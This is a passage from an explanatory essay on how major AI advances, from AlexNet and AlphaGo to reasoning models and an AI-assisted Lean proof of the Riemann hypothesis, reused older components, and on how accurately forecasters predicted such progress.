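| AlphaGo (2016) | Convolutional network trained with backpropagation (27 years), policy-gradient learning (24), Monte Carlo tree search (10) | A network that estimates who is winning | GPU time, which also paid for millions of practice games |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Next-word prediction (over 70), transformer (5), training on human preferences (5) | Size, and a chat format | Very large training runs |
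| Reasoning models (2024–2025) | Policy-gradient learning (over 30), written-out reasoning (2) | Joining the two on a large scale | Language models that could already solve some of the problems |
| Riemann proof (2026) | Stepanov's method (57), the proof checker Lean (13) | A new way to extend the method to whole numbers | Skilled mathematical work by AI |

The parts range in age from two years to more than 70, so there is no typical wait before a part is reused. For AlexNet and AlphaGo, the input that had recently become cheap was computing hardware. By 2024, that input was a good language model, which was itself a recent product of AI research.

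### AlphaGo

Go has far too many continuations for a program to examine them all. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted in 2006, concentrates on promising moves and judges a position partly by playing quick games from it to the end. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used neural networks to guide this search. A convolutional network learned from about 30 million positions in strong players' games and predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time. It then improved by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labeled examples. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins.

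The main addition was a second network, which estimated the chance of winning from any position. Training it on human games worked badly. Successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so the network memorized the games. DeepMind instead had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

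AlphaGo's timing fits the pattern well. GPUs had made large convolutional networks practical by 2012, and by 2014 two groups had used such networks to predict Go moves. But AlphaGo is a poor example of a new dataset causing an advance. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. It generated its data by playing itself, which took a lot of computation.

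### ChatGPT

The GPT models behind ChatGPT learn to predict the next token of a text. Claude Shannon was studying the predictability of English in the 1940s, and OpenAI applied the transformer to the task in 2018. It then mostly enlarged the network and the training text. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, almost 700,000 times as many as AlexNet. The resemblance to 2012 weakens at this scale, because GPT-3 needed an organization willing to spend millions of dollars on one training run.

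OpenAI had a reason to expect that the money would be well spent. Early in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + a · C⁻ᵇ,

where C is training compute, a and b are constants, and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured b at 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, a tenfold increase in computation removes about 19% of the loss above E, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much computation.

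A scaling law is a measured regularity and not a part of GPT-3, so a list of the model's components leaves it out. It still mattered, because it turned a hunch that bigger networks would be better into a forecast that people could base a budget on.

ChatGPT also needed a second stage of training, because a model that merely continues text may respond to a question with more questions. In this stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to give each answer a score r that agrees with their choices:

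probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model scores answers, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. The formula comes from a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had used this procedure in 2017 to teach simulated robots. When OpenAI applied it to language models that follow instructions, in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, adding an existing component improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times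 larger.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, along with its training method, in January 2025. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that large language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. The learning rule used to train R1 is a policy-gradient method, a family that dates from 1992.

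Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program finds that four of them reach the right answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, each solution's score is its reward minus the average:

right: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

wrong: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training makes the steps in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts has a chance of about 0.002%.

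Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, counts reinforcement learning on checkable answers among the few recent changes in method that had a large effect. He adds that it worked because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 this way without first training it on worked solutions, and its score on a difficult high school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The policy-gradient method needed a model that could already do some mathematics, much as the convolutional network needed more images and faster chips, and this explains much of the timing.

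### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which helps to determine how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model, Claude. Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). By the next day several independent programs had accepted the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

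Joining a language model to a proof checker explains why mathematicians could trust the result within a day, but much less about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The combination was at least two years old, since DeepMind's AlphaProof had used Lean to solve olympiad problems in 2024. Writing Lean had also become easier before November. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but that theorem already had a proof. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis that summer and failed, but improved a bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it.

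The mathematics also changed by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Alpöge's account, whose timeline starts on October 6 with a result OpenAI had announced and ends with the proof on November 16. The argument is based on one Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers.

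Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested √X lifts, or 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

The proof also recombines older mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In the weakest sense, every formal proof is a recombination because it builds on existing axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that this one rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, but those axioms don't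 explain why the proof came in 2026.

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Williams, had expected a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a connection, but it is too early to be sure. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide within two days of the release, but it still assumes thirteen steps of the argument without proof. By November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues had reduced the 17 million lines of Lean to about 76,000, which should make the new ideas easier to find.

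The case also shows that a list of components can leave out how capable each one was. The models of 2024, August 2026 and November 2026 would all be listed as "a language model", but they differed enormously in ability. The components explain the proof only if their capabilities are taken into account, and the explanation should also include Alpöge's months of expert guidance.

### New ideas or new data?

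The researcher Jack Morris thinks that the field's major advances needed hardly any new ideas. His 2025 essay, reprinted by Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI*, matches each of four breakthroughs with a source of data that researchers had not used on a large scale before. Deep networks learned from ImageNet and transformers from web text. Training on human feedback used people's judgments, and reasoning models used verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that if nobody had invented AlexNet or the transformer, another design would have learned from the same data.

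Morris's main evidence is an attempt to replace the transformer in a language model with a state-space model, a relative of the recurrent network. After about a year and hundreds of adjustments, the new model did about as well as the transformer on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it, and he expects the next breakthrough to come from video or robots.

That inference is too strong, because two designs can reach the same score without either having learned all it could from the data. The Olmo Hybrid experiment is evidence against the inference, since the hybrid matched the transformer's exam score with about half the text.

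The dates are also a problem. Web text was already in use years before the transformer appeared. According to Wissner-Gross's essay for Edge, Google's 2005 translation program used more than 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages. That is about six times as many as GPT-3 trained on. Compilers are older still. A compiler can supply training data only once a model writes programs that sometimes work, so better models created this data source. The same is true of AlphaGo's practice games.

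Millidge makes a more modest case for data. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes the improvement to Qwen3's training text, much of it generated by other models to resemble tasks people care about. He admits that he is arguing from experience, and proposes testing the claim directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation.

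Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. They then trained models on the different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

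This supports Millidge more than Morris. Most of the newer collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, so the improvement came from better ways of choosing text, not a new source. One such method is to train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, and that is as much an idea as a new kind of layer. Patel and Han also warn that the main benefit of newer designs may have been to keep very large training runs from breaking down. An experiment with small networks cannot measure that benefit.

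### A few changes that grew with scale

Gundlach and colleagues reach a different answer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Starting from this figure, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements responsible.

The first experiments were ablations on a small transformer. Each changed the neurons' function, the position markers, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer, and measured how much computation the network then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of these changes affected that amount by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Adding published estimates for better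 data, better tokens and mixture-of-experts models raised the total gain to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The next experiments varied the size of the networks, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Changing four of the modern transformer's parts back to older versions left the rate at which loss fell with scale nearly the same. The newer parts therefore gave a roughly fixed benefit, while the benefit of the transformer itself grew with scale.

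Scaling laws show how this can happen. If the older design has exponent b₁ and the newer one b₂, and both approach the same minimum loss, the newer design is more efficient by a factor of

f = k · C^(1 − b₁/b₂),

where C is the computation that the older design uses and k is a constant. With equal exponents, the advantage stays at k. With invented exponents of 0.08 and 0.1, it grows as C^0.2, so it becomes ten times larger whenever C becomes 100,000 times larger.

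Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the training compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain, and dividing computation better between parameters and data gives a 3.7-fold gain. The other changes they included give a combined gain of about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add up, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

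The factor of 3.7 involved no new component. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending extra computation mostly on larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times as much computation calls for ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from small networks. It is uncertain whether the developers of many models followed that advice. If they did, correcting the measurement behind it helped more than any single component in the ablations.

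The factor of 352 is much less certain than the small-scale results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and calls the extrapolation heroic. That version put the total at 6,930, about twice the later total. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

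Even a much smaller gap would weaken Morris's claim that LSTMs could have taken the transformer's place, because they would still have needed many times the computation to learn as much. Newer recurrent designs might have needed less. The conflict with Patel and Han is smaller than it looks. Their comparison starts in 2019 with a model that was already a transformer, so it misses the largest change in design. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on datasets, and they measured how well a model predicts text instead of how well it answers questions.

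*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another interpretation of the result. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger systems. With less computation, they might have looked for and found methods that suit small networks.

### Combinations that led nowhere

Successes alone cannot show how often combining promising parts works. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind joined a neural network to a separate memory that it could read and write, much as a computer does. This neural Turing machine learned from examples to copy and sort short lists. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton described a capsule network, in which each small group of neurons represents a part of an object and properties such as its position and angle. It misclassified only 0.25% of the MNIST digits and was good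 at telling overlapping digits apart.

Both designs came from leading laboratories, trained with backpropagation and addressed real weaknesses of existing networks. Someone looking for the next AlexNet could reasonably have picked either one, but neither became a standard design. (The neural Turing machine did use a form of attention to search its memory, so one of its parts succeeded elsewhere.)

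Even if every breakthrough combines older parts, a promising combination of older parts may still be unlikely to become a breakthrough. Suppose researchers try 1,000 promising combinations and five become breakthroughs. Each combination then had only a 0.5% chance. The real proportion is unknown, because nobody keeps a list of the failures.

Published successes are not a reliable guide either. Davis Blalock, then a graduate student at MIT, and his colleagues compared 81 methods for pruning neural networks (removing parts to make them smaller). In an article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Blalock said that after fifty papers it was still unclear which methods were best, and that some of the reported gains may not have existed.

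It is also hard to know whether a method that has failed so far would work at a larger scale. A method whose benefit grows with scale can look unremarkable on a small network, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do harm at small sizes and help at large ones. Nobody has trained a capsule network with anything like the computation used for GPT-3, so the poor results of capsule networks apply only to the sizes that people have tried.

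## Did anyone foresee these advances?

A forecast can be right about what a system will be able to do, when it will do it, or which method will produce it. Being right about one of these is little evidence of being right about the others. Someone who predicted in 1990 that neural networks would win at image recognition would have been as right about the method as someone who predicted it in 2011, but would have had to wait 22 years.

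### Expectations before 2012

Much of what people say about expectations before AlexNet comes from later memories. Papers and contest records from the time are better evidence, though researchers rarely predicted specific dates or scores. In 2010, for example, Cireşan's group pointed to faster hardware, a good guess about where improvement would come from, but gave no date. In 2011 his group and LeCun's both entered convolutional networks in the traffic sign contest, so they clearly expected such networks to do well on images.

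Yet neither group entered the ImageNet challenge in its first two years. Russakovsky and colleagues list 21 entries by teams from 2010 to 2012, and AlexNet was the only deep network among them. The absence of others could suggest that even proponents of deep networks had doubts, but they may have lacked software more than confidence, since Krizhevsky needed about a year to write fast enough code.

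Hinton expected neural networks to succeed but was partly wrong about how. The revival he led in 2006 relied on pretraining without labels, which AlexNet did not use. Schmidhuber's group was closer, because by 2010 it was training deep networks with plain backpropagation on GPUs. Sutskever perhaps came closest, since in 2011 he picked both the method and the dataset. But this comes from the Computer History Museum's 2025 account, and he may not have written down how well he expected the network to do.

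The doubters also left little in writing. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had already won the argument when they said that computer vision had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks and that a leading conference had rejected LeCun's paper. They may have exaggerated the opposition in hindsight, but the entry lists support their account. Most of the field had been wrong about the method, and the speed of its reversal, which took about a year, also supports them. The 2013 challenge drew 24 teams, more than the first three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%.

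### Moravec's forecasts from hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did publish dates. He thought AI was mainly waiting for faster computers, so he estimated how much computation a brain does and when a cheap machine would match it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

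1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check this estimate. Its chips did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate, and it had roughly equaled Garry Kasparov at chess. But the check works only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction.

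Moravec's forecasts had changed a good deal by then. The earlier rows of the table come from his own recollection in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | After about ten years of effort on the scale of the Apollo program |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
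| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

The first two dates depended on crash programs that never happened, so they are hard to judge. The last two relied only on the falling price of computation, and they have held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can in theory do about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second.

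The trend also gets close to AlexNet. Moravec wrote that individual AI programs had 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second available in 1998 and that this figure was doubling every year. Fourteen more doublings give about 8 × 10¹² in 2012. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards could in theory do 3.2 × 10¹², which is less than two years behind. (The comparison is rough, because a graphics card reaches that speed only on work it can divide among its cores.)

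Moravec's economic predictions were less accurate. He expected that within a decade supercomputers would be powerful enough to imitate a person, but thought nobody would dedicate a twenty-million-dollar machine to this when there were already millions of people. He therefore expected AI to arrive only once computers were cheap. Companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on a single training run, because they can sell copies of the result to many customers.

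He foresaw this copying. He expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers grew, and described big factory computers that would process large training sets and pass the results to many smaller machines. This is a good description of how companies train and distribute models today, though it would fit several learning methods besides neural networks. He was less accurate about the route to intelligence. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he proposed developing robots in stages that followed the evolution of the brain, but language models learned mostly from text, without first mastering what an insect or a mouse can do.

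In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered for progress. He argued that if it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. AlexNet doesn't settle the question, since it came from two students with two gaming graphics cards, but later laboratories concentrated their computers on a few enormous projects.

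### Was 2012 a jump?

The figures through 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. The 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error at about 5%. The winning entry in 2012 averaged several networks, as in most years.

| Year | Winning top-5 error (%) | Fall in percentage points | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
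| 2010 | 28.2 | | |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 41% |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 47% |

The drop in error in 2012 stands out in percentage points, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors. From 2012 to 2015 the error fell by an average of 38% a year, close to the 41% of 2012 itself. AlexNet therefore looks like the first step of a faster trend, since progress would have returned to its old pace after a one-time jump.

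In late 2011, nobody could have seen the faster trend. Extending a straight line through the first two results gives an error of 23.4% for 2012. At that rate, AlexNet made 4.4 years of progress in one year, or almost six years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error.

But two results make a very weak trend, because a straight line always fits two points exactly and so can't show how much results normally vary. Only four teams entered in 2011. If the Xerox team had not entered, Amsterdam would have won with 31.0%, and the winning error would have risen from 2010 to 2011, a trend that would never reach AlexNet's result. Xerox's own error, however, fell by 7.8 points between 2010 and 2011, and at that pace AlexNet represents only 1.3 years of progress.

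The organizers also changed the categories between 2010, 2011 and 2012, so the three contests were not equally difficult. This may be why the 2012 runner-up, with an error rate of 26.2%, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. But a change in difficulty can't explain AlexNet's lead, because AlexNet also beat the older methods easily on the 2010 images.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet did not gain more than ten years, whether one uses the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. This agrees with the calculations above, but it has the same weakness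 of relying on a two-point trend.

Larger jumps have happened elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts chose technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its counts don't show how often jumps occur in general.

Training compute shows no jump in 2012 either. Sevilla and colleagues found that it began growing faster, and their result is nearly the same whether they date the change to 2010 or 2012. A forecaster who missed this change and extended the earlier trend, a doubling every 21.3 months, from 2010 to 2022 would have predicted growth of about 110-fold. At the actual rate, a doubling every 5.7 months, compute grew about 40 million-fold.

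Even the earlier trend is uncertain, because it relies on 19 systems spread over 58 years. The trend ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, but the two 2007 language models on Epoch AI's list used thousands of times as many.

Extending the faster trend could also mislead. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated from 15 systems that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020. Sevilla and colleagues cite a count in which GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero.

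### Forecasting contests since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began paying forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. They also underestimated the MMLU exam score, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. They overestimated the score on a test with images altered to cause errors, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

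Forecasters expected scores of about 50% on MATH in 2025, but Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, set a record of roughly that level earlier. The size of the error depended partly on luck, because Google released Minerva on the day of the forecast deadline. The best score a day earlier was still about 7%, which would have made the forecast for the deadline too optimistic.

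In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that forecasters did better the next year. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, near the middle of the range he had published in July 2022. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind, the company whose forecasters had missed in the first round, missed again, with the MMLU result far outside its range. Steinhardt had publicly warned that this forecast was too low.

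A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, including experts in the topics and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting world events. One question was about AI achieving a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

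General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because the same participants expected too much progress in clean energy. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

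More recent forecasts have been more accurate about benchmarks than about money. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, grades his own forecasts and other people's. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That row uses a measure from the evaluation group METR that rates a software task by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

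| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion |
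| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Longest task that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of his panel, but the survey's respondents had predicted a higher score for a date a year earlier, and they were right. Most of them had come to the survey through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The choice of respondents evidently makes a large difference to a median forecast.

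Todd blames part of his error on reading percentages too literally. A rise from 2% to 4%, he writes, is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, make this easier to see:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds roughly double in both cases, whereas a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter. The best FrontierMath score before the survey was 2.0%, so the odds grew 34-fold during 2025. Continuing at that rate for nine more months would have given a score of 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%.

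This calculation makes the forecast look easier than it was. OpenAI's o3 model, announced just before the start of 2025, scored 24%. Starting from that score, the same method predicts only 55% for September 2026. As with the ImageNet results of 2010 and 2011, the prediction depends on which two points one uses.

Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one problem on that list, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November with the proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between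 solving hard problems with known answers and making discoveries that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a more accurate forecast in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described rapid progress toward superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to 75% in July. Todd puts the figure at 70% to 90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected an annual revenue rate of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

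According to Todd, company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with only one hit among five settled forecasts, but that is a very small sample and the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions. One of the misses was Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. He had been right about neural networks in 2012, but he overestimated how quickly they would change radiology.

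Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This matters when judging their overall record, since nearly all the large underestimates concern tests and revenue.

Long-range forecasts have moved less than the results might suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and superforecasters gave 2047. Both dates assume that such AI arrives this century, and each group put the chance of that at 80%. On a separate scale of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters, who had started lower, had raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts since the summer of 2025.

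### Predicting the method

Entrants in forecasting contests usually give only a score and a date, so it is hard to tell whether they were right for the right reasons. Steinhardt, however, also published his reasoning. For MMLU, he correctly expected most of the improvement to come from larger language models. For MATH, he listed several possible improvements and thought they could easily add 14 points in total. The actual gain was about 18 points, and he had named most of its likely sources.

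He had missed the simplest one, that larger models would also train on more data. He had also assumed that each new record would build on everything in the previous one, but the new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that received much less extra training on mathematical text than Minerva had.

Todd's forecast of which methods would drive progress has also held up so far. In March 2025 he expected four sources of progress to keep working through 2028: training larger models on more text, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time per answer, and building agents that carry out long tasks. All four were already in use when he wrote, so his forecast was easier than Steinhardt's, and much easier than picking convolutional networks for ImageNet would have been in 2010, when every team that entered used something else.

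## Can the next breakthrough be predicted from its parts?

If new AI systems mostly join old components, it is tempting to look for the next breakthrough among the components that already exist. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The next breakthrough will mostly use existing parts.
2. Someone who knows the field can pick out those parts beforehand.
3. One input is still too scarce or expensive, and anyone can watch its price fall.
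4. Such a person can therefore anticipate the breakthrough and roughly when it will come.

The end of 2010 is a good date on which to test this, because AlexNet was then less than two years away.

### The view from the end of 2010

| What AlexNet needed | Situation at the end of 2010 |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation in deep networks, without pretraining | Cireşan's group had just set a record on handwritten digits with it |
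| Convolutional network | LeCun's group had trained one 21 years earlier |
| Labeled photographs | The first ImageNet challenge had released more than a million |
| Graphics card | The GTX 580 had gone on sale in November, at first with less memory than the cards AlexNet used |
| Rectified linear units | Nair and Hinton had published them that year |
| Fast GPU code for large convolutional networks | Krizhevsky had started on it but was far from finished |
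| Dropout | Nobody had published it |

A forecaster could have bought, downloaded or read about everything in the table except dropout and the finished code. The argument's premise that AlexNet mostly used existing parts is therefore correct.

Picking out the right parts would have been much harder, because other parts looked better. Hand-designed features and a support vector machine had just won the ImageNet challenge, and many supporters of deep networks thought that pretraining was essential. A shortlist of four training methods, four designs, four datasets and three kinds of processor would have given the forecaster 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 possible systems. The new digit record was only a weak reason to rank AlexNet's combination near the top, since results on digits had previously been a poor guide to results on photographs.

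Computation had the steadiest price trend. Moravec's 1998 figures, 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second for an AI program and a doubling every year, give a rough date. If one instruction counts as one operation, training AlexNet in a week takes

4.6 × 10¹⁷ / 604,800 ≈ 7.6 × 10¹¹ operations per second,

or about 1,500 times as many. That is between ten and eleven doublings, which gives a date of 2008 or 2009. If the machine runs at 31% of its top speed, as AlexNet's cards did, the date is 2010.

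This is close, but the calculation uses the amount of computation AlexNet would need, which nobody knew in 1998 or 2010. Without that number, a price trend can't give a date. By the end of 2010, price was no longer the main obstacle, since gaming cards were cheap and ImageNet was free. Researchers still lacked convolution code and a remedy for overfitting. Neither had a price trend to follow, and both depended on what a few people decided to work on.

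So in 2010 the argument would have supported a forecast that learned features might soon overtake hand-designed ones, and that a convolutional network on graphics cards was one of the likelier ways this would happen. That forecast would have been useful, though it would not have included the year or the size of the win.

### How inventors search

The hard part of predicting a breakthrough from its parts is drawing up a shortlist that contains the right answer. The number of combinations to check is a smaller problem, though it is a common objection. Fifty parts taken four at a time make 230,300 combinations, but most make no sense, such as four datasets and no way of learning from them. The 192 systems on the imaginary shortlist are few enough to consider one by one.

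Patents show how inventors narrow down the possibilities. The US Patent Office describes what is new in each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, found that 77% of patents from 1790 to 2010 have at least two codes. In the 19th century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations kept pace with the number of patents. Throughout the period, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40% reused an old one.

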